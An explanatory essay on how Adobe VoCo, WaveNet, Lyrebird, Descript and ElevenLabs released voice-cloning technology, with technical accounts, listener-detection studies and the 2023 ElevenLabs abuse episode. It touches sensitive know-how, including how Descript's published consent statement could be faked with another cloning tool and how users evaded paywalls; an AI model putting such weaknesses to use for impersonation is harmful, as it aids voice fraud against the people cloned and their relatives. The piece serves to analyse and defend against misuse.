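# How Lyrebird, Adobe VoCo, WaveNet and later voice-cloning companies chose what to release

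## What did Adobe and DeepMind show in 2016, and what did they release?

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. Phone assistants and screen readers depend on it, usually with a stock voice recorded by an actor. Voice cloning uses recordings of a particular person to produce new speech that sounds like them, with or without their agreement. Between 2016 and 2018, three groups showed how convincing synthetic speech had become. Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop, demonstrated a speech editor called VoCo. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a speech model called WaveNet. Lyrebird, a startup in Montreal, opened a voice-cloning tool to the public. Each group had to decide who could use its system, in what form and under what checks.

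The form of a release matters a good deal for misuse. At a stage demo, outsiders hear only the examples the presenter picked and get nothing to run. A research paper gives them the method, so a competent team can try to rebuild the system with its own data and computers. A hosted service runs on the company's machines and customers send in text or recordings, so the company can check who they are, keep logs and ban people. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for download. Anyone can run the model without the developer's involvement, and the developer cannot take it back. Adobe began with a demo and DeepMind with a paper, both at the cautious end of this range, though caution was not necessarily the reason.

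### VoCo on stage

In November 2016, Zeyu Jin, a Princeton doctoral student interning at Adobe, demonstrated speech-editing software at Sneaks, a show at Adobe's annual MAX conference where staff present unfinished work. ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone's mouth* describes the demonstration. Jin played a clip of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key recalling that he jumped out of bed and kissed his dogs and his wife, in that order. When Jin edited the transcript, the audio changed to match. He first put the wife before the dogs, then had Key say he kissed "Jordan" (Jordan Peele, Key's comedy partner and the host of the show), and finally that he kissed Jordan three times. An ordinary audio editor can reorder recorded words, but the new software also let Jin type words Key had not said in that sentence and hear them in Key's voice. Jin said it needed about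 20 minutes of a person's speech.

Journalists immediately asked Jin about misuse. He told them that the team hoped users would have the "personal constraint of not using it in a bad way", and that otherwise Adobe would have to find a way to protect the feature and detect its use. Vincent, writing for the music-technology site Gearnews, reported that Jin ended his stage presentation by saying the team was also working on a watermark to identify edited audio. TechRadar's *Adobe has created Photoshop for your voice (sort of)* likewise reported that Adobe was already working on watermarking and detection software. These were statements of intent, and the technical paper that followed in 2017 doesn't mention a watermark. IEEE Spectrum's *Forging voices and faces* pointed out that a watermark helps only if the people making synthetic media choose to add one.

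Critics worried about evidence and fraud. Eddy Borges Rey, who taught media at Stirling University, told the BBC that such tools make it harder for lawyers and journalists to rely on recordings. He also predicted, in remarks repeated in HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words Coming Out Of Your Mouth*, that a commercial VoCo would face a legal backlash like the one Photoshop faced after advertisers misused it. Matt Lewis of the security company NCC Group told Archer News, for *Magic voice editor stirs concern*, that attackers might pose as friends or relatives to get secrets from their victims. Adobe's own examples were much tamer, such as one on its website about a client who wants a last-minute change to a voiceover when the artist is already on a plane to Hawaii.

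### How VoCo built a word

Jin told fxguide, for *What sorcery is this?*, that VoCo's method came out of his doctoral work at Princeton and did not use a neural network. Many viewers had assumed that it did. VoCo instead cuts and rejoins pieces of recorded speech. *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017), a paper for SIGGRAPH, the main computer-graphics conference, sets out the procedure.

The software starts from a recording of a speaker and its transcript. It splits the transcript into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, and marks where each one begins and ends in the audio. It then picks the stock text-to-speech voice that sounds closest to the speaker and has that voice read the same transcript. By comparing the human and synthetic versions of each sentence, the software works out how the sounds of one voice correspond to those of the other.

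When the user types a new word, the stock voice produces a robotic reading of it. The software then searches the real recording for snippets that match this reading and join smoothly. The final edit leaves out the robotic reading. To build "purchase", VoCo took the opening from "pursue", the middle from "speeches" and the ending from "this".

The search has two stages. The first works on phonemes and keeps only the combinations with the fewest joins, giving preference to sounds whose neighbours also match. The second chooses exactly where each snippet starts and stops, by minimising a total cost:

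$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\alpha\,S(q_i,R_i)+\beta\,L(q_i,R_i)\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i+\sum_{i=2}^{n}D_i$$

$q_i$ is the *i*-th phoneme of the robotic reading, and $R_i$ is the stretch of real speech chosen for it. $S$ measures how different the two sound, and $L$ measures how different they are in length. $C_i$ is the penalty for a rough join inside a phoneme, and $D_i$ is the penalty for a rough join between one phoneme and the next. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (1 and 6 by default) set the balance, and changing them produces other versions of the word for the user to choose from. Finally, the software fades the new word into the sentence.

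### What the listening test measured

Jin and colleagues tested the result on paid listeners from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took four voices, two male and two female, from a public collection of recorded sentences, and gave VoCo 40 minutes of each, twice the amount mentioned on stage. They removed one word from each of 44 other sentences and had VoCo rebuild it. The listeners knew that a computer might have changed one word, and had to say whether each recording was original or edited.

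They judged VoCo's fully automatic edits to be original 57% of the time for the female voices and 68% for the male ones. *Technology edits voices like text* (Emery, 2017), Princeton's own account of the work, gives a figure of "more than 60 percent", which is roughly the average of the two. Jin's earlier method, which VoCo improved on, reached 43% and 53%. When a person touched up the difficult words by hand, VoCo's figures rose to 71% and 76%.

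The test was harder to pass than everyday listening, since people don't usually listen for doctored words. But the listeners heard only one altered word in an otherwise genuine sentence, so the result is little evidence of whether VoCo could have faked a speech. The VoCo paper says the method could manage only a word or a short phrase, because stock voices have unnatural rhythm and intonation over longer stretches and VoCo reproduces them. Much of the press coverage missed this limit. Vincent wrote that the software could make a person say anything, and fxguide wrote that it could create whole new sentences.

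The comparison with human editors is, to my mind at least as telling as the headline figure.

Jin and colleagues asked two audio experts to assemble four words by hand from 80 seconds of recordings, which took them between 15 and 36 minutes per word. VoCo took about a minute to process the recordings and less than a second per word, and listeners rated its versions of all four words higher. A skilled person could already forge a word in 2016, but VoCo removed the need for skill and most of the labour.

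### Why VoCo never shipped

VoCo never became a product. There is little evidence for the common explanation that Adobe withheld it on ethical grounds after seeing its dangers, though this may be partly true.

Adobe's staff commented publicly on VoCo in the company's user forum, and their posts do not suggest that Adobe had renounced the technology. On 8 November 2016, within days of the demo, an employee wrote in Herman's *Beta Testing #VoCo* (2016), a thread started by a freelance audio editor, that VoCo was "still a research prototype" and that Adobe had no plans yet to release it in any product. In June 2017 an employee wrote that it was too early for even a private beta test. The employee acknowledged "ethical concerns", but added that editors had been able to change a speaker's message by hand for decades. The employee personally favoured research into watermarks, and promised to spread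 the word if Adobe ever had something to test.

The talk of lawyers and liability came from other people. In Herman's thread, a volunteer with the forum title "Community Expert" wrote in 2019 that no corporation of Adobe's size would ever release such a tool. He argued that he had read Adobe correctly because nobody there had told him otherwise. He also wrote the accepted answer in *Is Adobe VoCo dead?* (2018), a thread by the user "Delete my posts please", where he guessed that somebody had "possibly" foreseen a backlash over lost work for voice actors. Others in that thread were sure that the CIA had bought VoCo, or that the demo was fake.

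Journalists later explained why Adobe didn't release VoCo with more confidence but no better sources. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Has Us Asking* (2024) said Adobe "clearly" realised the risks outweighed the benefits, but its next sentence said the legal department had more likely objected. B&T's *Adobe Sneak Previews New Deep Fake Capability Prototype* (2024) blamed a backlash for the disappearance of a different voice demo, from MAX 2019, which needed only 30 seconds of audio. Adobe showed that more powerful version on the same stage three years after VoCo, which suggests it had not given up voice cloning on principle.

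There is no documented statement from Adobe that it withheld VoCo because of possible misuse. The closest thing to an explanation is Adobe Research's *Peek behind the Sneaks* (January 2017), a short notice that sent readers to an article about VoCo and "the controversy and opportunity in innovation". The notice gives no reason for holding VoCo back, and the article does not seem to have survived online.

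Adobe may also have had more ordinary reasons for not releasing VoCo. Steve Hammond, an Adobe director, said in Dentsu's *A sneaks peak into a probable future* that only about 60% of Sneaks end up in a product, though he was speaking of the show at another Adobe conference. VoCo could not produce long passages, and Jin already expected neural networks to overtake its method. Adobe did keep a commercial interest in it. Adobe and Princeton applied for a patent in October 2017, Jin, Mysore and colleagues' *Text-based insertion and replacement in audio narration* (2019), and received it in July 2019, though a company can patent something it doesn't intend to sell. Caution may well have influenced the decision too, but nobody outside Adobe can say how much.

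Adobe also published its method. The project page by Jin and colleagues offered the paper, a video and the test results, but no code. A capable speech group could have started from the paper, but a podcaster or fraudster without technical skill could not have used it.

### From VoCo to Firefly

Jin finished his doctorate and joined Adobe, where he is now a senior research scientist. In 2020 Adobe's speech researchers set out to build a tool that would translate a video and keep the speaker's voice. Jin presented it at MAX in 2023 as Project Dub Dub Dub, and by July 2025 Adobe was selling it as Translate Audio and Translate Video in Firefly, its family of generative AI models. Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* (2025) names Jin as a key contributor.

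The team had to rebuild the model completely to turn the stage demo into a product. It auditioned 7,000 voices and hired 480 speakers for training data, and extended the tool from six languages to more than 20 languages and dialects. It also added safeguards that make it easy to detect when someone has added a new voice to a video, or when a celebrity's face appears in one. Jin said an impressive demo is "a completely different thing from a product that's reliable", which may be as good a clue to what happened to VoCo as anything on the forum.

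Firefly's translation does clone voices, but the cloned voice says what the speaker said, translated into the new language, whereas VoCo let the user type anything. That difference could shrink, since the researchers mention transcript editing among the controls they are exploring.

### WaveNet

DeepMind's paper came out in September 2016, two months before the VoCo demo. Most text-to-speech systems at the time were either concatenative or parametric. Concatenative systems joined pieces of recorded speech, as VoCo did. Parametric systems predicted a compact description of the sound, and a program called a vocoder turned it into audio that often sounded muffled. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) had a neural network produce the sound wave directly, without joining recorded pieces or using a vocoder.

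Digital audio is a long list of numbers, called samples, and WaveNet worked with 16,000 of them per second. The network predicts each sample from the ones before it. In symbols, the probability of a whole recording $\mathbf{x}$ is the product of the probabilities of its samples:

$$p(\mathbf{x})=p(x_1)\times p(x_2\mid x_1)\times p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\times\cdots$$

At each step the network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values for the next sample. The program picks one, adds it to the list and starts again. To predict well, the network needs a long run of earlier samples, so its designers used layers that skip over more and more of them. The first layer looks one sample back, the next two, then four, and so on up to 512. Ten such layers cover 1,024 samples, while ten ordinary layers would cover 11. But 1,024 samples last only 64 milliseconds, so the team stacked several blocks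 of these layers to reach 240 milliseconds in its text-to-speech system, about the length of one or two short syllables.

The designers controlled the network's output by giving it extra inputs, including the speaker's identity and a description of the text's phonemes, syllables and stresses.

In the listening tests, paid native speakers rated the naturalness of 100 sentences from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which system had produced them.

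| Speech | US English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric system | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recording | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed about half the gap between the best older system and a human voice in English, and about two thirds of it in Mandarin. The version in the table used pitch predictions from a separate model. Without them, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words, probably because its 240-millisecond memory was too short to capture the intonation of a sentence.

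These scores measure naturalness. They don't show that WaveNet could imitate a person of the user's choosing, and in 2016 it could not do so from a short clip. The text-to-speech models each learned a single professional speaker, from 24.6 hours of recordings in English and 34.8 in Mandarin. A separate model learned 109 speakers from 44 hours of audio, or about 24 minutes each, and copied even their breathing and mouth noises. But it took no text as input, so it produced fluent babble. Users could also choose only among those 109 speakers, because the set was fixed before training. In 2017, Lyrebird introduced a way to clone a new voice from a minute of audio.

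DeepMind released the paper with a web page of audio samples but without code or trained weights. The paper omits details that someone rebuilding the model would want, such as the number of filters in each layer. Van den Oord and colleagues list voice conversion, which means making one person's speech sound like another's, among the promising applications, alongside music and speech enhancement. They do not discuss misuse or mention impersonation.

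Slow speech generation is a better-supported explanation for why WaveNet took so long to reach the public. WaveNet can process all the samples of a recording in parallel during training, but it must generate speech one sample at a time because each sample depends on those before it. One second of speech takes 16,000 passes through the network. Google needed a much faster version before it could use WaveNet for Google Assistant's voices in October 2017. In March 2018, it began selling WaveNet voices to developers through its cloud text-to-speech service. VoCo did not have this problem because it could generate a word in under a second.

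Google's cloud product was a hosted service with a fixed menu of voices. Customers could submit text, but they could not upload a recording of someone to clone that person's voice. This prevented the misuse that worried VoCo's critics, whether or not Google intended this. A fixed menu also suited the technology of 2016, which used many hours of studio recordings for each voice.

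## What did Lyrebird release, and was its case for openness sound?

In April 2017, five months after the VoCo demo, a new company in Montreal announced that it could clone anyone's voice from one minute of audio. Its founders, Alexandre de Brébisson, Kundan Kumar and José Sotelo, were doctoral students at MILA, the University of Montreal's machine-learning laboratory. According to *Lyrebird*, a profile by their startup investor Y Combinator, the system came out of several months of research there. They named the company after an Australian bird that can mimic car alarms and camera shutters. From the start, the company's website had an ethics page, where the founders argued that making voice cloning available to everyone would remove its danger.

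### One minute of audio

The founders introduced the system with a synthetic conversation in which Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton discussed the startup, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*. They planned to sell an API that would let other companies' software send in text and get speech back. Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice* listed planned uses, including audiobooks in famous voices, video games and speech for people with disabilities. But the API was still in development and had no launch date. In April 2017 outsiders could listen to samples but couldn't run the system, which was no more access than Adobe had given them.

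Lyrebird needed far less than VoCo's 20 minutes of audio because it generated speech with a neural network instead of reusing pieces of the recording. The network first learned from other speakers how text becomes speech. NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio* gives a figure of ten hours of audio per speaker for this stage. Much of what a network learns this way applies to any voice, such as how letters correspond to sounds and how each sound changes next to its neighbours. A new speaker's recording only has to supply what is particular to that person.

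"Different voices share a lot of information," de Brébisson told Scientific American, adding that a minute of audio was enough to capture much of what he called a voice's DNA. The company said it compressed this information into a "unique key" that its network could combine with any text. The key appears to have let Lyrebird add new speakers' voices, which WaveNet could not do because its set of speakers was fixed.

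De Brébisson also said that Lyrebird was much faster than WaveNet and could produce "thousands of sentences in one second", which matters for live conversation. The comparison was loose, because the version Neowin quoted gave a speed of 1,000 sentences in under half a second on clusters of graphics processors but left out the number of processors. Nobody from the WaveNet team was available to comment.

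Lyrebird's sound quality was less impressive than its speed. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved with the company, heard a buzz and a slightly robotic tone. He heard none of the breaths and lip smacks of real speech, which WaveNet had reproduced. He thought these flaws still gave the fakes away, and that convincing copies in real time were a few years off.

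### The case for giving it to everyone

Futurism's *This New Tech Can Copy Anyone’s Voice* quoted the ethics page at the greatest length. Courts and the public treat voice recordings as strong evidence, the founders wrote, and their own software called that into question because it made recordings easy to manipulate. They listed what could follow: misled diplomats, fraud and other harms from stolen identities. Their remedy was publicity. By releasing the technology to anyone, they wanted to ensure that "there will be no such risks", since everyone would soon know that a voice can be copied. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

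1. Somebody will build convincing voice cloning, whatever any one company decides.
2. Forged recordings do harm because people trust recordings.
3. Public release teaches people that recordings can be forged, so they become wary.
4. Forgery then loses its power to deceive.

The founders' argument depends first on the premise that one company could not keep voice cloning out of the world by holding back. If it could, releasing the technology would create the danger that release was supposed to address. Sotelo stated this premise in remarks quoted by ETF Trends ("unfortunately, technology, it's not possible to stop it"), though the founders left it unstated in the other passages that journalists quoted.

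People had learned to doubt photographs once Photoshop let anyone doctor them, a precedent that Scientific American and The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice* (2017) both pointed out. The Next Web's writer thought Lyrebird might have a point, but still expected people to give sensitive data to a caller who sounded like a partner or relative.

By January 2018, Lyrebird had changed its wording. The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018) quoted the new version, which said the company was still making the technology available to anyone, but "introducing it incrementally so that society can adapt to it" and preventing harmful applications. The quoted passage no longer included the hope of "no such risks".

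This is a substantial change, because the two versions justify different ways of releasing the technology. If knowing about voice cloning protects people, then a fast and complete release protects them soonest. A company that releases in stages has accepted that the technology can do harm while people are still learning about it. Lyrebird had also begun offering to check whether a recording was authentic, which makes sense only if wary listeners cannot always tell for themselves.

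### What people could actually use

The product was much narrower than either statement. When The Next Web's reporter tried the public beta that January, he had to read out 30 sentences as they appeared on the screen, about a minute of speech. He could then type any text and hear it in his own voice, which he found spooky. He could not upload a minute of someone else's speech, such as Kim Jong-un's, from a video clip.

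Lyrebird had promised its technology to anyone, and it built a consent check into the one tool that anyone could use. The check used randomly generated sentences, so nobody was likely to have an old recording of the target saying them. Descript, the audio-editing company that later bought Lyrebird, credited Lyrebird's team with working out why this helps.

Reading the sentences showed that the speaker was taking part, but not that they knew what the recording was for. The reading requirement also applied only to the public tool. Lyrebird said it could make high-quality voices of anyone whose permission the customer had. The Next Web's reporter could not establish how the company would verify that permission, or whether the person would have to read the sentences.

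The beta's narrow scope is also a problem for the argument. The public probably learned from the Trump, Obama and Clinton samples, and the press coverage of them, that voices can be copied, though neither gave anyone the means to copy a voice. Adobe's demo had already spread much the same warning without a release. Trying the beta on their own voices may well have convinced a few people, but the third step of the argument depends on publicity, which doesn't require a public tool.

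### Can wary listeners hear a fake?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, accepted the argument's first step. He told Scientific American that there was no way to prevent people from using the technology for fraudulent audio, and that the risk of hearing a fake was "the new reality". He was much less hopeful about the third step. In *Forging Voice*, a short blog post from that May, Schneier (2017) identified live phone calls in a familiar voice as the larger danger. "I don't think we're ready for this," he wrote, because people use voices to identify one another all the time.

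In the comments below the post, Clive Robinson argued Lyrebird's side better than the company had. He wrote that businesses trusted documents from the first fax machines as they trusted mailed ones, and learned to check them only after one or two frauds against banks. He expected people to learn to check voices too.

Robinson's remark distinguishes two ways awareness could help. People who expect fakes might get better at hearing them, or they might stop relying on their ears and confirm who is calling another way. Most experiments have tested only the first, with poor results.

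Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs that matched a clone with its real speaker, all pairs with two real clips of one person, and 11% of pairs with two similar-sounding people. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were artificial and had heard examples, recognised clones as AI 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

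*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger study, collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone and its source as the same person in 59% of responses. That figure partly reflects the difficulty of the task, since even two different genuine recordings of one person were judged to match only 69% of the time.

The flaws that Baumann heard in 2017 no longer help listeners much in identifying cloned voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones made from about four minutes of audio each could sound as real as human voices. Each experiment had 50 listeners. However, the team had edited breaths and clicks out of both the human and cloned recordings, which removed some of the cues Baumann was listening for.

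Listeners also have some ability to detect artificial voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people could tell real voices from artificial ones significantly more often than chance. The lowest figure comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which listeners judged only 37.5% of scam-call clips correctly. That result deserves little weight because the study had just 22 listeners and 16 clips, and it used stock AI voices. The human actors also had to read out scripted "uh"s and "um"s, which may be why most listeners took most of the human clips for AI.

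Training seems to help people spot fake speech only a little. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people, who spotted 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved the results only slightly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 listeners about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Their judgments barely improved, although their brains began to respond differently to the two kinds of speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a somewhat better result among undergraduates. After a short lesson on what to listen for, they became more accurate on clips they had been unsure about, but the survey still calls the gains from such training modest.

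### More suspicion, aimed badly

If Lyrebird was right, listeners should have grown harder to fool as voice cloning became common knowledge. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which players hear one clip at a time and decide whether it is real, and they compared 1,768 players with 472 who had played it in 2021. The table compares their results with those of Barrington and colleagues.

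| Listeners | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 players | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 players | 71% | 36% | 35 points |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 28 points |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis. The figures support the first claim better than the second. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips fake, whether real or not, and so caught more fakes. They caught slightly fewer, which means they had become worse at telling real clips from fake ones. This is most likely because the fakes had improved, since players caught only 61% of those from commercial services.

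The comparison has other weaknesses. The players were volunteers, and some of the real clips in 2026 came from a collection that did not exist in 2021, so the recordings may account for part of the change. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning and whose voices were in the game. Accuracy rose a little with practice and instant feedback, from 67% in players' first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, though better players may simply have played longer.

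If the growth in suspicion is real, it is a mixed success for Lyrebird. The founders wanted people to doubt recordings, and people now seem to doubt them more, but they cannot tell which ones to doubt. A listener who rejects a third of genuine clips is harder to fool with a forgery but also harder to convince with a real recording. The first worry on Lyrebird's ethics page was that recordings would lose their value as evidence, and general suspicion causes this even where nobody has forged anything.

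Warnings seem to change what people do. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI callers with stock voices could extract sensitive information from 240 participants. Of those given no warning, 77% disclosed it, compared with 33% of those given the strongest warning. This supports Robinson's forecast more than Lyrebird's, since people can hang up and call back without being able to recognise a fake voice. The effect is large, but a fraudster who keeps calling could still deceive many people at a 33% success rate. The founders were right that public knowledge offers some protection, but wrong to hope that it would leave "no such risks".

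Fear may weaken that protection further. The Standard's *20 minutes of terror AI boosts US voice impersonation scams* describes a mother in Buffalo, New York, who got a call from someone who sounded like her 16-year-old son, crying for help. The tone and cadence matched, and she still believes the voice was his. Most of the experiments used strangers' voices and calm listeners. Relatives may be better at noticing a bad copy, but they may be too frightened to listen for one.

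### The sale to Descript

In September 2019 the founders sold Lyrebird to Descript, whose software lets people edit a recording by editing its transcript. *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding* (2019) noted that the public demo appeared to be gone and that Lyrebird's website now led to a page on Descript's. The cloning technology became Overdub, which lets podcasters fix a line by typing the correction, much as Jin had demonstrated on Adobe's stage three years earlier.

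Descript kept Lyrebird's consent check and made it central to its policy. Its 2019 ethics statement, quoted by Digital Trends, promised that individuals could create a model only "of their own voice". After a documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain used a clone of his voice, Descript's chief executive, Andrew Mason, defended a strict rule in *Thoughts on cloning voices of the deceased*. He argued that once a company starts judging which unapproved clones are ethical, "it won't be long before anything goes".

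The rule has since loosened a little. Descript's *Ethics Statement* now promises that customers can create only voices "authorized by the voice's owner", so one person can clone the voice of another who agrees. According to Descript's *Create a custom voice clone*, the speaker reads aloud a statement of about 60 words, which begins with a request for "an artificial version of my voice" and then describes the Earth's mountains, oceans and cities. The reading serves as both consent and the sample for the clone. A collaborator who cannot record in the app can send in a recording of the statement.

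Descript used to ask speakers to read aloud for at least ten more minutes and to acknowledge that the account's owner, and anyone the owner shared access with, could generate speech in their voice. The current statement has no such warning. A collaborator now consents to a voice "that I can use", although the account holder will type the text.

The published wording also gives less protection than Lyrebird's random sentences did. An impostor still won't find the statement in an old interview, but can look up the text in advance and have another company's cloning tool read it in the target's voice. Descript refuses audio from an artificial source but doesn't explain how it would recognise it, and in its ethics statement it answers "It's unclear" to the question of how to detect deepfakes.

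The rule excludes some people with good reasons to want a clone. Descript will not copy the voice of anyone who cannot record the statement, so people who have already lost their speech cannot have their voices cloned, even if they have hours of old recordings. In 2017, Lyrebird advertised speech for people with disabilities as one use of its technology.

Descript could impose its constraints only on its own customers, and it wrote that it hoped other companies would adopt similar ones. But Consumer Reports later examined six cloning products, including Descript's, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning.

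## What happened when ElevenLabs opened voice cloning to the public in 2023?

Researchers and officials had been recommending precautions like Descript's consent rule since 2019, but could not make companies adopt them. In January 2023, ElevenLabs, a British speech startup, let anyone clone a voice from an uploaded recording. Within a week, people were misusing the tool and the company was asking the public how to stop them.

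### Advice that bound nobody

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, broke the release decision into what to release, when and to whom. A developer could publish a paper without code, release stronger versions in stages, or make people apply for access. For products that can impersonate someone, they listed four safeguards: require that person's consent, avoid making fakes harder to detect, add a watermark, and keep a central record of what the software produces. They cited Lyrebird's prompted sentences as one example of a safeguard. They thought none of these measures was perfect and developers should combine them.

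Their most useful idea for this case is the "access ratchet". A new capability does little harm while criminals don't know about it, can't operate it or can't profit from it. Once it is easy to use and has proved profitable, developers generally can't take it back. A free website can suddenly remove the need for skill. Delaying release can therefore still help even if the technology is bound to spread, because it gives others time to build defences. They pointed out that callers in the US could easily fake the number shown on a recipient's screen, which would make cloned voices more useful to scammers. They explicitly declined to argue for any one approach to release.

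The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a workshop on voice cloning in January 2020. FTC staff warned on the event page, *You Don't Say* (2020), that cloning could help scammers who call posing as a grandchild in trouble or a boss ordering a payment. According to VentureBeat, John Costello, a hospital speech specialist, proposed putting an audio fingerprint in every generated voice. Ashish Jaiman of Microsoft said that its customers could clone a voice only if they showed that the speaker had agreed. Siwei Lyu, who studies faked media, expected consumers to develop "some kind of immune system" within about five years, but later listening experiments have not supported this.

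The workshop produced suggestions, and Microsoft's condition applied only to Microsoft's customers. Mona Sedky, a Justice Department lawyer, said prosecutors could already charge people who used cloned voices for fraud, but that it was unclear whether making a clone without permission was a crime. The FTC was still collecting ideas in April 2024, when it announced a contest's winners in *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024).

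### A week in January

Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, formerly of the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs to dub films and narrate books. The company opened its beta to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia*. Users uploaded about a minute of clean speech, typed some text and heard it in that voice. They didn't have to read a prompt aloud, so a podcast clip worked as well as a recording of themselves. The tool was free and users could stay anonymous. Microsoft had a similar system, VALL-E, but had not released it.

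ElevenLabs probably expected people to want to clone celebrities' voices, since its own publicity included a video of Leonardo DiCaprio speaking in other famous people's voices. The news agency AFP described the video in *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (SpaceDaily, 2023).

By Sunday 29 January, users of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive humour, were posting cloned voices in bulk. Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice's technology site Motherboard, found a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf*, and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks about a congresswoman. Other clips were harmless jokes. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reports that its journalists used the tool to make a cloned President Biden announce an invasion of Russia. They also found guides on 4chan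 to using the software and evading its limits on free audio.

On Monday, ElevenLabs (2023) thanked Twitter users for a "crazy weekend" and acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It said people were "overwhelmingly" putting the technology to positive use and that it could trace any generated audio back to the user. It then listed three possible remedies and asked for opinions.

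The journalists' evidence that the clips came from ElevenLabs was circumstantial. Cox relied on a 4chan post that contained a large collection of clips and a link to the beta, and Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* (2023) cautioned that ElevenLabs' software might not have made all of them. AFP found many posts naming the company, and some users who said ElevenLabs had banned them. The strongest evidence came from ElevenLabs, which soon blamed "free anonymous accounts" for the malicious content. This establishes that its tool produced some of the abuse, though the company gave no details of individual cases.

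### Six possible safeguards

By 1 February, ElevenLabs had chosen the least restrictive measure it had suggested, a payment requirement, and added a detector and bans. The table compares these with the measures it had suggested but not adopted.

| Measure | Status in February 2023 | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details before cloning | Adopted | Casual, anonymous abuse | Anyone with a few dollars or a stolen account |
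| Full identity check | Floated | Most anonymous abuse | People with false papers, or who don't mind being known |
| Sample read from a prompt | Floated | Cloning from old recordings | A speaker tricked into reading, or a faked reading |
| Staff review of every request | Floated | Obvious clones of famous people | Clones of private people the staff don't recognise |
| Public detector | Announced | Doubt about where a clip came from | The making and sharing of the clip |
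| Bans | Adopted | Repeat abuse from one account | The first clip, or a new account |

The prompted sample was the only one of the six measures that directly addressed the consent of the person cloned, and Lyrebird had used it five years earlier. Reviewing each request by hand could also have covered consent, but only if staff had asked for proof of it. The measures ElevenLabs chose mostly made users easier to identify and punish. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, the company conceded that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse" but said it would make people "think twice".

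There is some evidence that it did. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime*, the security company Recorded Future (2023) observed that viral ElevenLabs clips had shifted from offensive to comic after the change, while 4chan and Reddit users complained that the company was "killing their fun". Criminals looked for free or anonymous alternatives, which the analysts thought sounded much worse. However, Recorded Future described posts it had seen and did not count them, and the clips may have changed because the novelty of celebrity abuse had worn off.

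The paywall did little to stop more determined users. That spring, Recorded Future's analysts could still upload samples of celebrities, politicians and executives "without issue", and they found criminals increasingly discussing the sale of compromised paid accounts. They reported that premium cloning services usually cost no more than $5 a month.

ElevenLabs was also not the only source of the technology. For *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023), the Associated Press used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. This supports Lyrebird's premise that no single company could prevent the spread of voice cloning. It supports releasing a tool without checks less strongly, because ElevenLabs' tool was better and easier to use than most of the free ones, and Ovadya and Whittlestone expected quality and ease of use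 to turn a capability into a problem.

A year later, Staniszewski told Bloomberg that 99% of the use cases the company saw were "in a positive realm", and that five of its 40 staff worked on moderation. He didn't explain how the company had arrived at the 99% figure. It may well be roughly right, but it is not very reassuring, because a damaging clip can be under a minute long and ElevenLabs said it had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If 1% of that was harmful, it would amount to more than a year of continuous speech.

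### Complaints, fraud and voice passwords

Voice actor Allegra Clark came across a TikTok video in which a video-game character she plays appeared in a sexually suggestive scene, speaking lines Clark had never recorded. She asked ElevenLabs to take the audio down and prevent further cloning of her voice. According to *Keep Your Paws Off My Voice* (Shrivastava, 2023), the company replied that it had not determined that its technology made the clip and that it would act immediately only against hate speech or defamation, and it never followed up.

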